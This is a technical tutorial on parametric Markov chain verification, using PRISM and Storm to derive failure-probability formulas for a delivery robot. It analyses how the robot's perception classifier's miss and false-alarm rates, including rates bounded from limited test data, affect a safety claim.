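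$$\frac{\bigl(p+(1-p)q\bigr)(1-q)}{1-q^2} = \frac{p+(1-p)q}{1+q}$$

The right-hand side is shorter because 1 − *q*² factors as (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*), and the factor 1 − *q* cancels. To keep the expressions short, a tool has to look for such factors after every step.

The order in which states are removed affects the amount of work but not the resulting function. Removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors requires up to 100 updates, while removing a state with one of each requires only one. The size of the expressions on the transitions also affects the work, so tools use rules of thumb to choose an order. PRISM's manual page *Parametric Model Checking* lists six possible orders, including a random one. By default, PRISM starts near the target states and works backwards.

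A time limit calls for a different calculation. Junges and colleagues recommend multiplying by the transition matrix once for each step allowed, which avoids creating a copy of every state for every step. For the delivery robot there is a shortcut. If *e* is the denominator of *F*, the robot is still on its way after *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and the probability of failing within *n* steps is

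$$F_n(a,b) = F(a,b)\,\bigl(1-(1-e)^n\bigr)$$

For ten steps and the rates above, this is about 0.0017. A step here means one row of the table, which is two or three transitions in the seven-state chain.

### From regular expressions to PARAM

Daws, who introduced this way of deriving the function, took a detour through the theory of formal languages. He treated the chain as a finite automaton, a machine that reads strings of letters, and each transition probability as a letter. State elimination is a standard way to turn an automaton into a regular expression, a compact notation for all the strings that lead to a target. Write *h*′ for 1 − *h*, and likewise for the other symbols. The delivery robot's expression is then

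$$(h a' \mid h' b r' \mid h' b' g')^{*}\,(h a \mid h' b r)$$

The bar means "or" and the star means "repeated any number of times". The robot takes any number of steps that don't end the run, then one step that ends in failure. Replacing each bar with a plus sign, multiplying adjacent letters, and replacing a starred expression *E*\* with 1/(1 − *E*) gives the probability, which is again *F*(*a*,*b*).

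Going through a regular expression takes a lot of computation because letters cannot be simplified the way probabilities can. The expression *pq* | *pq*′ must keep both halves, although as a probability it is just *p*. Hahn and colleagues cite a proof that the length of the regular expression for *n* states can grow like *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, which is faster than any fixed power of *n*.

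They dropped the regular expressions and put rational functions on the transitions from the start. Each elimination step then adds, multiplies and divides these functions, and common factors cancel immediately. The gain is largest when most transition probabilities are plain numbers, because these combine into other numbers. The method takes on the order of *n*³ operations on rational functions, but the functions can still become very large.

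Hahn and colleagues built this method into a tool called PARAM and added a step that merges states with equivalent behaviour before elimination. They tested it on Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it around a group. On a model with 19,192 states, elimination took 504 seconds without merging. Merging left 33 states, and eliminating them took negligible time. On a model with 591,455 states, PARAM did not finish within an hour without merging, but it took only 14 seconds to merge the model down to 127 states and 7 more to eliminate them.

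Merging states does not shrink a chain whose states all behave differently. Hahn and colleagues found this for Zeroconf, a protocol that computers use to pick a network address. A classifier model in which speed, position and distance all affect the outcome may have just as few states to merge.

### Solving the equations as a matrix

The seven-state chain can also be written as a system of equations, one for each state that is not absorbing. Let **x** be the list of failure probabilities from *drive*, *obstacle*, *clear*, *brake* and *cruise*, in that order. Then

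$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & h & 1-h & 0 & 0\\ 1-a & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & b & 1-b\\ 1-r & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1-g & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ a\\ 0\\ r\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix *A* contains the probabilities of moving among the five states, and **c** contains the probabilities of failing in the next move. (Textbooks usually call this vector **b**, but *b* is the false-alarm rate here.) The state *done* does not appear because its failure probability is 0. Without that value, its equation would be *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies.

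Moving *A***x** to the left side gives (*I* − *A*)**x** = **c**, where *I* is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants. A determinant is a sum of products of matrix entries, so if the entries are polynomials, the failure-probability function is a ratio of two polynomials. For the robot, the determinant of *I* − *A* is the denominator of *F*.

The usual way to solve such a system is Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one row from the rows below until the matrix is triangular. Junges and colleagues show that state elimination performs essentially the same arithmetic. State elimination has the advantage that it can discard states once they become unreachable, because the user wants the failure probability from only one state.

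Both methods divide at every step, and with symbols in the matrix each division produces a rational function. To keep these functions short, the tool computes the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator and cancels it. For polynomials in several parameters this computation is expensive. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, avoid it with fraction-free Gaussian elimination, a technique that mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. It works in the same way with whole numbers:

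$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&3&1\\ 4&1&5\\ 6&7&2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 2&3&1\\ 0&-10&6\\ 0&-4&-2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 2&3&1\\ 0&-10&6\\ 0&0&22 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method multiplies crosswise instead of dividing. The −10 in the second matrix is 2 × 1 − 4 × 3. In the next step, the bottom right corner becomes (−10) × (−2) − (−4) × 6 = 44. The method then divides by 2, the top left entry, and gets 22. This division never leaves a remainder, whatever numbers the matrix starts with. Ordinary Gaussian elimination would have produced the fraction −11/5 in the same corner. The general rule for step *m* is

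$$a_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{a_{mm}\,a_{ij} - a_{im}\,a_{mj}}{a_{m-1,m-1}}$$

where the divisor is the diagonal entry used in the previous step, or 1 in the first step. With polynomials in the matrix, the division is again exact, so every entry stays a polynomial and the tool never has to search for a common factor. The division also keeps the polynomials small. Without it, their degree (the highest total power in any term) could double at each step, from 1 to 1,024 after ten steps. With it, the degree after ten steps is at most 11.

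Hutschenreiter and colleagues added the method to Storm and compared it with the tool's existing solvers, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. These are some of their times for state elimination and for the fraction-free method:

| Model | Equations | Parameters | State elimination | Fraction-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state linked to every other | 5 | 30 | 42 s | 2.1 s |
| Every state linked to every other | 6 | 42 | over 30 min | 221 s |
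| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 16 | 5 | 31 s | 9.4 s |
| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 31 | 5 | 1,597 s | 622 s |
| Zeroconf | 1,002 | 2 | 45 s | 49 s |
| Crowds, without merging | 2,928 | 2 | 5.5 s | 1,272 s |

The fraction-free method did best on small systems with many parameters, where the other solvers spent most of their time computing common divisors. It did far worse on the large Crowds model, probably in part because this first implementation stored every matrix entry, including the zeros that make up most of a large chain's matrix. The comparison also somewhat overstates the method's speed, because its results may still contain common factors. Removing them took another 415 seconds for the Israeli–Jalfon model with 31 equations. Storm's other existing solver handled that model in 369 seconds, faster than either method in the table.

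For classifier models, the choice of method depends on the shape of the chain. A chain with few states and a separate rate for every pair of classes resembles the top rows of the table, while one with thousands of positions and two error rates resembles the bottom row. If the chain has no cycles, as in the example of the car approaching a pedestrian, the denominators stay constant and the fraction-free method saves little work. Salmani and Katoen (2021) treat the miss rates of pregnancy tests for cows as parameters in *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*. They also mention decomposition, which solves a chain in pieces.

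### Running PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm both read the following description of the delivery robot. The two error rates are constants without values.

```
dtmc

const double a;           // miss rate
const double b;           // false-alarm rate
const double h = 0.01;    // obstacle appears
const double r = 0.001;   // impact during a sudden stop
const double g = 0.1;     // arrival

module robot
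  // 0 drive, 1 obstacle, 2 clear, 3 brake, 4 cruise, 5 fail, 6 done
  s : [0..6] init 0;

  [] s=0 -> h : (s'=1) + 1-h : (s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> a : (s'=5) + 1-a : (s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> b : (s'=3) + 1-b : (s'=4);
  [] s=3 -> r : (s'=5) + 1-r : (s'=0);
  [] s=4 -> g : (s'=6) + 1-g : (s'=0);
  [] s>=5 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

The word `dtmc` stands for "discrete-time Markov chain". Each line in the module gives a condition, then the possible next states with their probabilities. With the description saved as `robot.pm` and the query `P=? [F s=5]` saved as `robot.props`, either of these commands asks for the function:

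```
prism robot.pm robot.props -param a=0:1,b=0:1
storm-pars --mode solutionfunction --prism robot.pm --prop 'P=? [F s=5]'
```

With the values of *h*, *r* and *g* filled in and the decimals cleared, the function is

$$F(a,b) = \frac{1000a + 99b}{1000a - 9801b + 9900}$$

A tool may print the formula with the terms in a different order, or with the numerator and denominator multiplied by the same number. PRISM prints the range of parameter values, followed by the numerator and denominator in curly brackets with a bar between them. It uses exact arithmetic. Storm prints an ordinary fraction and assumes that the parameter values are graph-preserving.

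PRISM adopted its parametric method from PARAM, whose input language is an extension of PRISM's. According to PARAM's *User Manual*, a parameter declaration in PARAM begins with `param float` instead of `const double`. PRISM accepts parameters only in probabilities, not in the conditions or the next states, so structural numbers such as a car's top speed still need fixed values. PRISM's list of supported parametric queries also leaves out time limits. The modeller can impose a time limit by adding a step counter to the model, but the model then has many more states.

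### Checking the output

A wrong formula looks much like a right one, so it is worth testing. The simplest test is to pick values for the rates, substitute them into the formula, and run an ordinary check of the same model with the same values:

```
prism robot.pm robot.props -const a=0.02,b=0.05
```

The answer should be about 0.00265. A single match is weak evidence that the formula is correct. A test with *a* = *b*, for example, would not reveal that someone had swapped the two rates when copying the formula into a spreadsheet. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7, the correct formula gives 0.111 and the swapped one gives 0.095. Unrealistic rates like these are good for testing because they make every term large enough to affect the result noticeably.

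Copying errors happen, as in PRISM's manual, where a sample result has the denominator 8*x* − 12 but the explanation in the text gives it as 8*x* − 2. The numerator is 2*x* − 5, so at *x* = 0 the sample result is 5/12, while the version in the explanation is 5/2, which is impossible for a probability.

A small disagreement in the last digits between the formula and an ordinary check does not necessarily mean the formula is wrong. An ordinary check often starts from an estimate and improves it step by step. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018) point out in *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* that the usual implementation of this procedure is unsafe because it can stop before the estimate is accurate.

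An agreement between two runs also cannot reveal an error in the model, because both runs use the same description. Reasoning about the system independently can. Storm's documentation contains an example in which a sender transmits a file in two parts over unreliable channels, with up to five attempts for each part. An attempt succeeds if the message and its acknowledgement both get through, which has probability *z*, the product of the two channels' reliabilities. Storm prints the probability of an error as a polynomial with ten terms, which in terms of *z* is

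$$1 - 25z^2 + 100z^3 - 200z^4 + 250z^5 - 210z^6 + 120z^7 - 45z^8 + 10z^9 - z^{10}$$

It's hard to tell from this whether the model is right. But one part fails if all five attempts fail, which has probability (1 − *z*)⁵, and the transfer succeeds only if both parts do. The probability of an error should therefore be

$$1 - \bigl(1-(1-z)^5\bigr)^2$$

Multiplying this out gives exactly the ten printed terms. With both reliabilities at 0.85, *z* is 0.7225 and the result is 0.00329, which matches the value Storm reports for the same reliabilities elsewhere in the documentation.

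The two forms are mathematically equal but can give different results on a computer. If *z* is 0.999, the probability of an error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The short form gives nearly this value, but the long form adds and subtracts numbers as large as 250. Standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the long form's rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁴, which is larger than the answer. Gainer and colleagues report that expanded fractions often cause such problems and force users to switch to exact arithmetic. For a system with a very small failure probability, the analyst should therefore substitute the rates as exact fractions, such as 999/1000, and round only the final result.

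## Testing a safety claim against the formula

Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants to claim that at most one delivery in 200 ends in a failure. This safety claim is *F*(*a*,*b*) ≤ 0.005. At the estimated miss rate *a* of 2 percent and false-alarm rate *b* of 5 percent, *F* is 0.00265, so the claim holds. But the true rates may differ from the estimates, and the formula shows how much they can differ before the claim fails.

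### Tolerable error rates

With the robot's fixed values filled in, the claim is

$$\frac{1000a + 99b}{1000a - 9801b + 9900} \le 0.005$$

The denominator is positive for all rates between 0 and 1, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the direction of the inequality. Collecting the terms gives

$$995\,a + 148.005\,b \le 49.5$$

If *b* stays at 5 percent, *a* can rise to 4.2 percent, about twice the estimate. If *a* stays at 2 percent, *b* can rise to almost 20 percent, four times the estimate.

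On a graph with *b* on the horizontal axis and *a* on the vertical axis, the boundary between safe and unsafe classifiers is a straight line. It starts at *a* = 4.97 percent on the vertical axis and meets the horizontal axis at *b* = 33.4 percent. Every classifier on or below the line satisfies the claim. These are some points along it, with the miss rates rounded down:

| False-alarm rate | Highest tolerable miss rate |
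|---|---|
| 0% | 4.97% |
| 5% | 4.23% |
| 10% | 3.48% |
| 15% | 2.74% |
| 20% | 1.99% |
| 25% | 1.25% |
| 30% | 0.51% |

The boundary turns a requirement on the robot into a requirement on its classifier. The operator can ask the classifier's developers for a miss rate of at most 4.2 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, and the developers do not need to know anything about the robot's route. Both limits are needed because the tolerable miss rate depends on the false-alarm rate. The pair of limits is easy to test, but it rules out some classifiers that would satisfy the claim. For example, a classifier with a miss rate of 3 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent exceeds the false-alarm limit but satisfies the full inequality.

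Developers can also use the inequality to choose the classifier's alarm threshold. Along the boundary, each percentage point taken off the miss rate allows the false-alarm rate to rise by 6.7 points. If lowering the threshold adds more than 6.7 points of false alarms for each point taken off the miss rate, it reduces the margin.

Each tolerable rate holds only if the other rate equals its estimate, but a dirty lens could raise both at once. If both rates rise in the same proportion, the claim fails when they reach 1.81 times their estimates, at about 3.6 percent misses and 9.1 percent false alarms. Both are below the limits of 4.2 and 20 percent that apply when only one rate rises.

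### Slopes and proportional sensitivity

To see how much a small error in each rate matters, an analyst can compute the slopes of *F*. Let *N* be the probability that a step ends in failure, and *A* the probability that it ends in arrival. Then *F* = *N*/(*N* + *A*), and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = \frac{h\,A}{(N+A)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = \frac{(1-h)(r\,A + g\,N)}{(N+A)^2}$$

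At the estimated rates, the slopes are about 0.106 for misses and 0.013 for false alarms. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point increases *F* from 0.00265 to 0.00370, while the same rise in the false-alarm rate increases it only to 0.00278. In the false-alarm slope, the term *rA* comes from people running into the robot when it stops suddenly. The term *gN*, which accounts for about a fifth of the slope, comes from the longer trip, since a robot that stops for a false alarm loses a chance to arrive.

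The slopes show how *F* changes for equal percentage-point changes in the two rates. To compare equal proportional changes, the analyst multiplies each slope by its rate and divides by *F*. The result, which economists call elasticity, is 0.80 for misses and 0.25 for false alarms. A 10 percent increase in the miss rate, from 2 to 2.2 percent, therefore raises *F* by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in the false-alarm rate raises it by about 2.5 percent.

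Misses matter more by both slope and proportional sensitivity, but the two measures can rank the errors differently. If a new network cut the miss rate to 0.2 percent and left the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the slope for misses would still be about nine times the slope for false alarms. The proportional sensitivities, however, would be 0.29 for misses and 0.76 for false alarms, so doubling the false-alarm rate would raise the failure probability more than doubling the miss rate.

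The slope ranks the rates correctly if they are likely to change by similar numbers of percentage points. Proportional sensitivity is better if something, such as bad weather, might multiply all the rates by a similar factor. It fails for a rate estimated as zero, because it multiplies the slope by the rate and so gives zero however steep the slope is. When the analyst has a plausible range for each rate, the most direct comparison is to move each rate across its range while holding the other at its estimate. If the miss rate may lie between 1 and 3.5 percent and the false-alarm rate between 3 and 8 percent, moving the miss rate across its range changes *F* by 0.0026, and moving the false-alarm rate changes it by 0.0007.

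Slopes can also be obtained for models too large for a formula. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) estimate them from simulated runs. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (2023) addresses how to find the few parameters with the largest slopes.

A slope describes *F* only near the point where the analyst computes it. For misses, extending the slope in a straight line gives a tolerable rate of 4.23 percent, which matches the exact value. For false alarms, the same calculation gives 22.8 percent, but at that rate *F* is 0.0055, which is above the limit. The error grows with distance from the starting point. If a faulty camera raised the false-alarm rate to 90 percent, the straight line would give a failure probability of 1.4 percent, while the formula gives 9.9 percent. The analyst can't tell from the slopes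 alone that the estimate for misses is reliable and the one for false alarms is not.

### The worst point in a region

Test data usually support a range for each error rate, such as a confidence interval, rather than a single value. The ranges above, 1 to 3.5 percent for misses and 3 to 8 percent for false alarms, form a rectangular parameter region. The safety claim has to hold at every point in that region.

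For the delivery robot, one calculation settles this. Every quantity in the two slope formulas is zero or positive, so neither slope can be negative. *F* is therefore monotone, rising in both rates, and its highest value in the rectangle is at the corner where both rates are highest. The values at the four corners are:

| | False alarms 3% | False alarms 8% |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses 1%** | 0.00135 | 0.00196 |
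| **Misses 3.5%** | 0.00394 | 0.00469 |

The worst value, 0.00469, is below 0.005, so the claim holds throughout the region. The margin is narrow, because with a false alarm rate of 8 percent, a miss rate of 3.8 percent would violate the claim.

Monotonicity saves more work when there are more parameters. Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019), in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, point out that each monotone parameter removes one dimension from the region the analyst has to check. If a function of six error rates is monotone in four of them, the analyst can fix those four at their worst-case values and search only the rectangle of values for the other two.

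Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use monotonicity in this way for an underwater vehicle that searches for valves and turns them. Their Markov chain has six states and eight unknown probabilities, including the probability that muddy water leads to a catastrophic failure. They have lower and upper bounds for seven of the eight, based on prior knowledge and 49 simulated missions. They derive the formulas with PRISM and choose which bound to substitute by whether increasing the parameter raises or lowers the result. They calculate that the probability of completing the next mission is between 0.857 and 0.961, and that the probability of a catastrophic failure is between 0.0008 and 0.00155.

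### When checking corners fails

Consider a robot that approaches a fork between two aisles. It has a camera and a classifier on each side, and each classifier steers the wheels on its own side. If both classifiers are right, the robot takes the correct aisle. If both are wrong, it takes the other aisle, which is a detour but safe. If exactly one is wrong, the wheels work against each other and the robot hits the shelf in the middle. With the same error rate *e* on both sides and independent errors, the failure probability is

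$$F(e) = 2e(1-e)$$

Suppose *e* lies between 0.3 and 0.8. *F* is 0.42 at the lower end and 0.32 at the upper end, so a claim that *F* is at most 0.45 holds at both ends. But the claim fails at *e* = 0.5, where *F* is 0.5. The slope, 2 − 4*e*, is positive below 0.5 and negative above it. For a range entirely below 0.5, such as 0.01 to 0.1, *F* increases monotonically, so the upper end is the worst point. An analyst therefore has to establish monotonicity for the particular region being tested.

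If the two classifiers have separate error rates, *e*₁ and *e*₂, the function becomes

$$F(e_1,e_2) = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

If both rates range from 0.3 to 0.8, the highest value is 0.62, which occurs when one rate is 0.3 and the other is 0.8. Checking only the corner where both rates are highest would give 0.32. The full set of four corners does include the worst point here, and there is a simple rule for when it must. If no parameter appears with a power higher than one in the numerator or the denominator, the highest value over a box lies at one of its corners, provided that the denominator is never zero in the box. With all other parameters fixed, such a function of one parameter *x* and its slope are

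$$\frac{\alpha+\beta x}{\gamma+\delta x}, \qquad \frac{\beta\gamma-\alpha\delta}{(\gamma+\delta x)^2}$$

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on *x*, so moving *x* to one end of its range never lowers the value. Repeating this for each parameter leads to a corner of the box. The delivery robot's formula satisfies this rule, as does the fork's formula with separate rates. The fork's formula with a shared rate does not, because it contains *e*². The rule doesn't determine which corner is worst, so the analyst still has to check all of them. Six rates give 64 corners, which is manageable, but 90 rates give more than 10²⁷.

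### Proving monotonicity

The direct method is to differentiate the formula and show that its slope never changes sign in the region. One of Spel and colleagues' examples has the solution −*p*³ + *p*² + *p*. Its slope is −3*p*² + 2*p* + 1, which factors as (1 − *p*)(1 + 3*p*) and is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1. For longer formulas, the analyst can use a solver, a program for systems of inequalities, to check whether the slope is negative anywhere in the region. If the solver proves that the slope is never negative, the function never decreases there.

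Three well-chosen values are enough to show that a function is not monotonic. Another of the paper's examples, *p* + (1 − *p*)², equals 0.79, 0.75 and 0.91 at *p* = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, so it falls and then rises. Sampling cannot prove that a function is monotonic, because the function could change direction between the sampled points.

For large models, the formula and its derivative can be impractical to compute. Spel and colleagues prove that deciding monotonicity is in general at least as hard as checking whether a claim holds throughout a region. They therefore use a test that takes less computation, which proves monotonicity in many cases and otherwise returns "unknown". The test compares states by their probability of reaching the target, here the failure state, mostly by checking which states lead to which.

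In the seven-state chain of the delivery robot, the test works like this:

1. The state *brake* leads either to *fail* or back to *drive*. Since *fail* has a failure probability of 1, *brake* is at least as dangerous as *drive*.
2. The state *cruise* leads either to *done* or back to *drive*. Since *done* has a failure probability of 0, *cruise* is at most as dangerous as *drive*.
3. The false-alarm rate *b* appears only in the transitions out of *clear*. Raising it makes *brake* more likely and *cruise* less likely, so it moves probability from a safer state to a more dangerous one.
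4. The miss rate *a* appears only in the transitions out of *obstacle*. Raising it makes *fail* more likely and *drive* less likely, which again moves probability to a more dangerous state.

*F* therefore rises in both rates. This argument needs no formula and holds for any values of *h*, *r* and *g*.

Spel and colleagues tried the test on ten sets of models from the literature, and it proved monotonicity for all six that have it. For a Zeroconf model with 6,404 states, the test took less than a second, while deriving the formula took 1,090 seconds. With 102,404 states, the test took 3 seconds, and the derivation did not finish within four hours.

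For the robot at the fork, the test returns "unknown" even for error rates below 0.5, although the derivative shows that *F* is rising in this range. The test needs a higher *e* to have the same direction of effect in every state. After one correct report, a higher *e* makes failure more likely, but after one wrong report it makes failure less likely, because a second wrong report would restore agreement. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) speeds up such tests with a preprocessing step that merges some of the states with equal probabilities of reaching the target, without affecting whether the model is monotone.

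### Condition numbers for small changes

A classifier with three or more classes can get worse in several ways, since a correct report can turn into any of the wrong ones. A condition number covers them all with one figure. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, introduce it for the probability of reaching a set of states. They define the distance between the old and new probabilities out of a state as the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. If the miss rate rises by 0.001 and the detection rate falls by 0.001, the distance is 0.002. For a very small distance Δ, the probability of reaching the set changes by at most about κΔ, where κ is the condition number. κ equals half the difference between the largest and smallest slopes of that probability with respect to the state's outgoing probabilities.

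For the delivery robot's miss rate, the condition number κ is 0.053. This is half the slope of 0.106 because the distance includes the change in *a* twice, once for each possible report. With only two possible reports, κ provides no information beyond the slope.

It is more useful for the car that must stop for a pedestrian and has three possible reports. Starting at speed 10, the car makes ten decisions, whose condition numbers add up to about 0.57. So if the classifier's report probabilities change by a total distance of 0.02 at every decision, the probability of failing to stop can rise by about 0.011. The worst change turns correct reports into reports of "nothing", which do much more harm than reports of "object".

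Su and Rosenblum show the same effect with a frog that hops between four rocks. The frog has a 0.5 probability of reaching the fourth rock without landing on the third. With a condition number of 0.3125 and a distance of 0.004, this probability should change by at most 0.00125. It changes by exactly 0.00125 when the probability of a hop to the third rock falls by 0.002 and that of a hop to the fourth rises by 0.002. Another change of the same distance has no effect.

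The bound is approximate and can be too small. In Su and Rosenblum's Zeroconf example, a distance of 0.006 changes the result by 0.000048, slightly more than the predicted 0.000047. They describe the predictions as adequate but not rigorous. A condition number can therefore indicate that a claim is fragile, but not prove that it holds throughout a region.

In *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, Chen, Feng and colleagues also compute exact bounds, which do not require the change to be small. But the method gives each changing transition its own variable, so the bounds may be wider than necessary for a classifier whose error rates are the same at every step.

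### Finding the safe set by simulation

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, also look for the set of classifier characteristics that keep the whole machine safe, but they use a simulator instead of a formula. They choose a grid of characteristics, run simulated episodes at the grid points and count the failures. They add a point to the safe set when they have at least 95 percent confidence that the failure probability there is below the limit.

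Katz and colleagues test their method on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright with the help of a camera. They vary the typical sizes of the errors in the estimated angle and speed, and count a point as safe if the failure probability is below 10 percent. For comparison, they also ran 10,000 episodes at each of 441 grid points, or 4.4 million in total. Their method needs far fewer because it shares results between neighbouring points and directs new episodes to points that look safe or that it has rarely tried. It found most of the safe points after 500 episodes. After 2,000 episodes, it had wrongly classified two unsafe points as safe.

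They also applied the method to a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid other aircraft. The characteristics are the width of the camera's view and two numbers that describe how the chance of detecting another aircraft falls with distance. They chose a simplified detection curve that never exceeds the measured performance of the real networks. In 200 test encounters, this cautious model led to more near collisions than the real networks.

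Simulation suits machines whose movements are too complicated for a small Markov chain, but its results are statistical and cover only the points on the grid. It also needs more episodes when the failure limit is lower. If neighbouring points share no results, the method needs at least 28 episodes without a failure to accept a point at a limit of 10 percent, and at least 597 at the delivery robot's limit of 0.5 percent. The robot's formula gives the exact boundary for its model without any simulated episodes, but that boundary is subject to every simplification in the model.

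### What an assessor should see

An assessor who receives only the result "*F* = 0.00265, limit 0.005" cannot tell whether the claim would survive a small error in the rates. A fuller report for the delivery robot would contain the following:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit | Failure on at most 0.5% of deliveries |
| Estimate | 2% misses and 5% false alarms, failure probability 0.27% |
| Region | 1 to 3.5% misses, 3 to 8% false alarms |
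| Worst point | 3.5% misses and 8% false alarms, failure probability 0.47% |
| Margin at the worst point | 0.03 percentage points of failure probability, or 0.28 points of misses |
| First rate to break the claim | Misses, at 4.2% (false alarms at just under 20%) |
| Fixed values | Obstacle on 1% of steps, impact on 0.1% of sudden stops, arrival on 10% of clear steps without an alarm |

The report should also state how the analyst found the worst point, since the upper corner is the right choice only if *F* rises in both rates.

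The report should include the fixed values because the claim depends on them too. At the estimated error rates, obstacles could become about twice as common before the claim fails, but at the worst point it fails if they appear on 1.09 percent of steps instead of 1 percent. If the operator doesn't know the frequency of obstacles that precisely, it should be a parameter with its own range.

These figures usually become part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a sensitivity analysis of the argument itself. It assigns a confidence level to each piece of evidence and calculates how much confidence in the top claim would fall if one piece became doubtful. Confidence in a claim is different from the probability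 of failure, but both analyses are used to find the weak points that matter most.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that one hidden factor can weaken several branches of a safety argument at once. Their example is a safety case for a train control system with 42 pieces of evidence. A fictional reviewer had approved a 29-page report in less than three hours, and had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Doubting all her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about two thirds. Similarly, if a classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate come from the same test images, poor labels or unusually good weather could distort both. The report should therefore include the joint margin, a rise of 81 percent in both rates, alongside the margins for each rate alone.

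Hobbs and colleagues also object to results that look more precise than their inputs, such as a confidence of 73.3662625 percent calculated from rough guesses. The same objection applies to failure probabilities. The analyst should round them up and round tolerable error rates down, so that rounding cannot make a failed claim appear to pass. For example, with 2 percent misses and 20 percent false alarms, *F* is 0.0050001, but ordinary rounding gives 0.005, which appears to meet the limit.

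## Accounting for error rates estimated from limited test data

The delivery robot's estimated miss rate of 2 percent could come from 2 misses in 100 obstacle images or from 10 misses in 500. The formula gives the same failure probability either way, although the larger test is much stronger evidence. To account for the amount of test data, the analyst uses the test counts to construct a region of parameter values and bases the safety claim on the highest failure probability the formula gives in that region.

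### From counts to upper bounds

Suppose the classifier missed 10 of 500 obstacles and raised 100 false alarms on 2,000 empty images. Its observed miss rate is 2 percent, but its true miss rate could well be higher. A classifier with a true miss rate of 3 percent would miss 10 or fewer of 500 obstacles about 12 percent of the time. An upper confidence bound is the miss rate above which a result this good would be considered too unlikely.

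The Clopper-Pearson method, which statisticians also call the exact method, raises the assumed rate until the probability of seeing so few errors falls to a chosen level, here 2.5 percent. For *k* errors in *n* independent images, the bound *u* solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,u^i\,(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

In a spreadsheet, `BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n-k)` returns the answer. Because the robot's *F* rises in both rates, its worst value in the region is the one at the two upper bounds:

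| Obstacle test | Upper bound, misses | Upper bound, false alarms | *F* at the bounds | Claim of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 misses in 500 | 3.65% | 6.05% | 0.00455 | Supported |
| 2 misses in 100 | 7.04% | 6.05% | 0.00815 | Unsupported |

The best estimate of *F* is 0.00265 in both rows, so the claim may still be true, but the smaller test's hundred obstacle images are too few to show it. With 8 misses in 400, the bound on the miss rate would be 3.9 percent, and the claim would pass.

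Many textbooks approximate the upper bound as the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small counts. For 2 misses in 100, this gives 4.7 percent instead of 7.0. A classifier with a true miss rate of 4.7 percent would miss 2 or fewer in 100 about 14 percent of the time, well above the intended 2.5 percent.

### Bounds that have to hold together

The claim depends on both bounds holding. If each one holds in 95 percent of tests and the two tests are independent, both hold in 0.95², or about 90 percent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5 percent chance of failure among the bounds. With 2.5 percent each, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. This is why the equation above has 0.025 on the right.

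An ordinary two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side, so its upper end equals the one-sided 97.5 percent upper bound. An analyst who also wants a lower limit for *F* needs four bounds, each at 98.75 percent confidence.

More parameters mean stricter bounds. For 10 misses in 500, the upper bound on the miss rate grows like this:

| Bounds that must hold together | Level of each | Upper bound |
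|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 3.65% |
| 6 | 99.17% | 4.1% |
| 90 | 99.94% | 4.9% |

Increasing the number of bounds from 2 to 90 raises the upper bound by little more than one percentage point. Splitting the errors among many parameters loosens the bound on the total error rate more. Suppose a ten-class classifier got 9 of 500 images of one class wrong, assigning one to each of the nine other classes. With 90 bounds in total, each of these nine error rates has an upper bound of about 2 percent, so the region allows a total error rate of almost 18 percent for this class. Bounding the total directly at the same confidence level gives 4.7 percent. The analyst can add that bound to the region as an extra constraint, or use the total error rate and each wrong class's share of it as the parameters from the start.

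The result is also somewhat conservative, because *F* can exceed its value at the corner only if at least one rate exceeds its bound, and even then the other rate may be low enough to compensate.

### When a test finds no errors

If the true error rate is *x*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent images is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *x* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 97.5 percent confidence, the bound is about 3.7/*n*. The zero in the TaxiNet table comes from 2,101 images, so its 95 percent upper bound is 0.14 percent.

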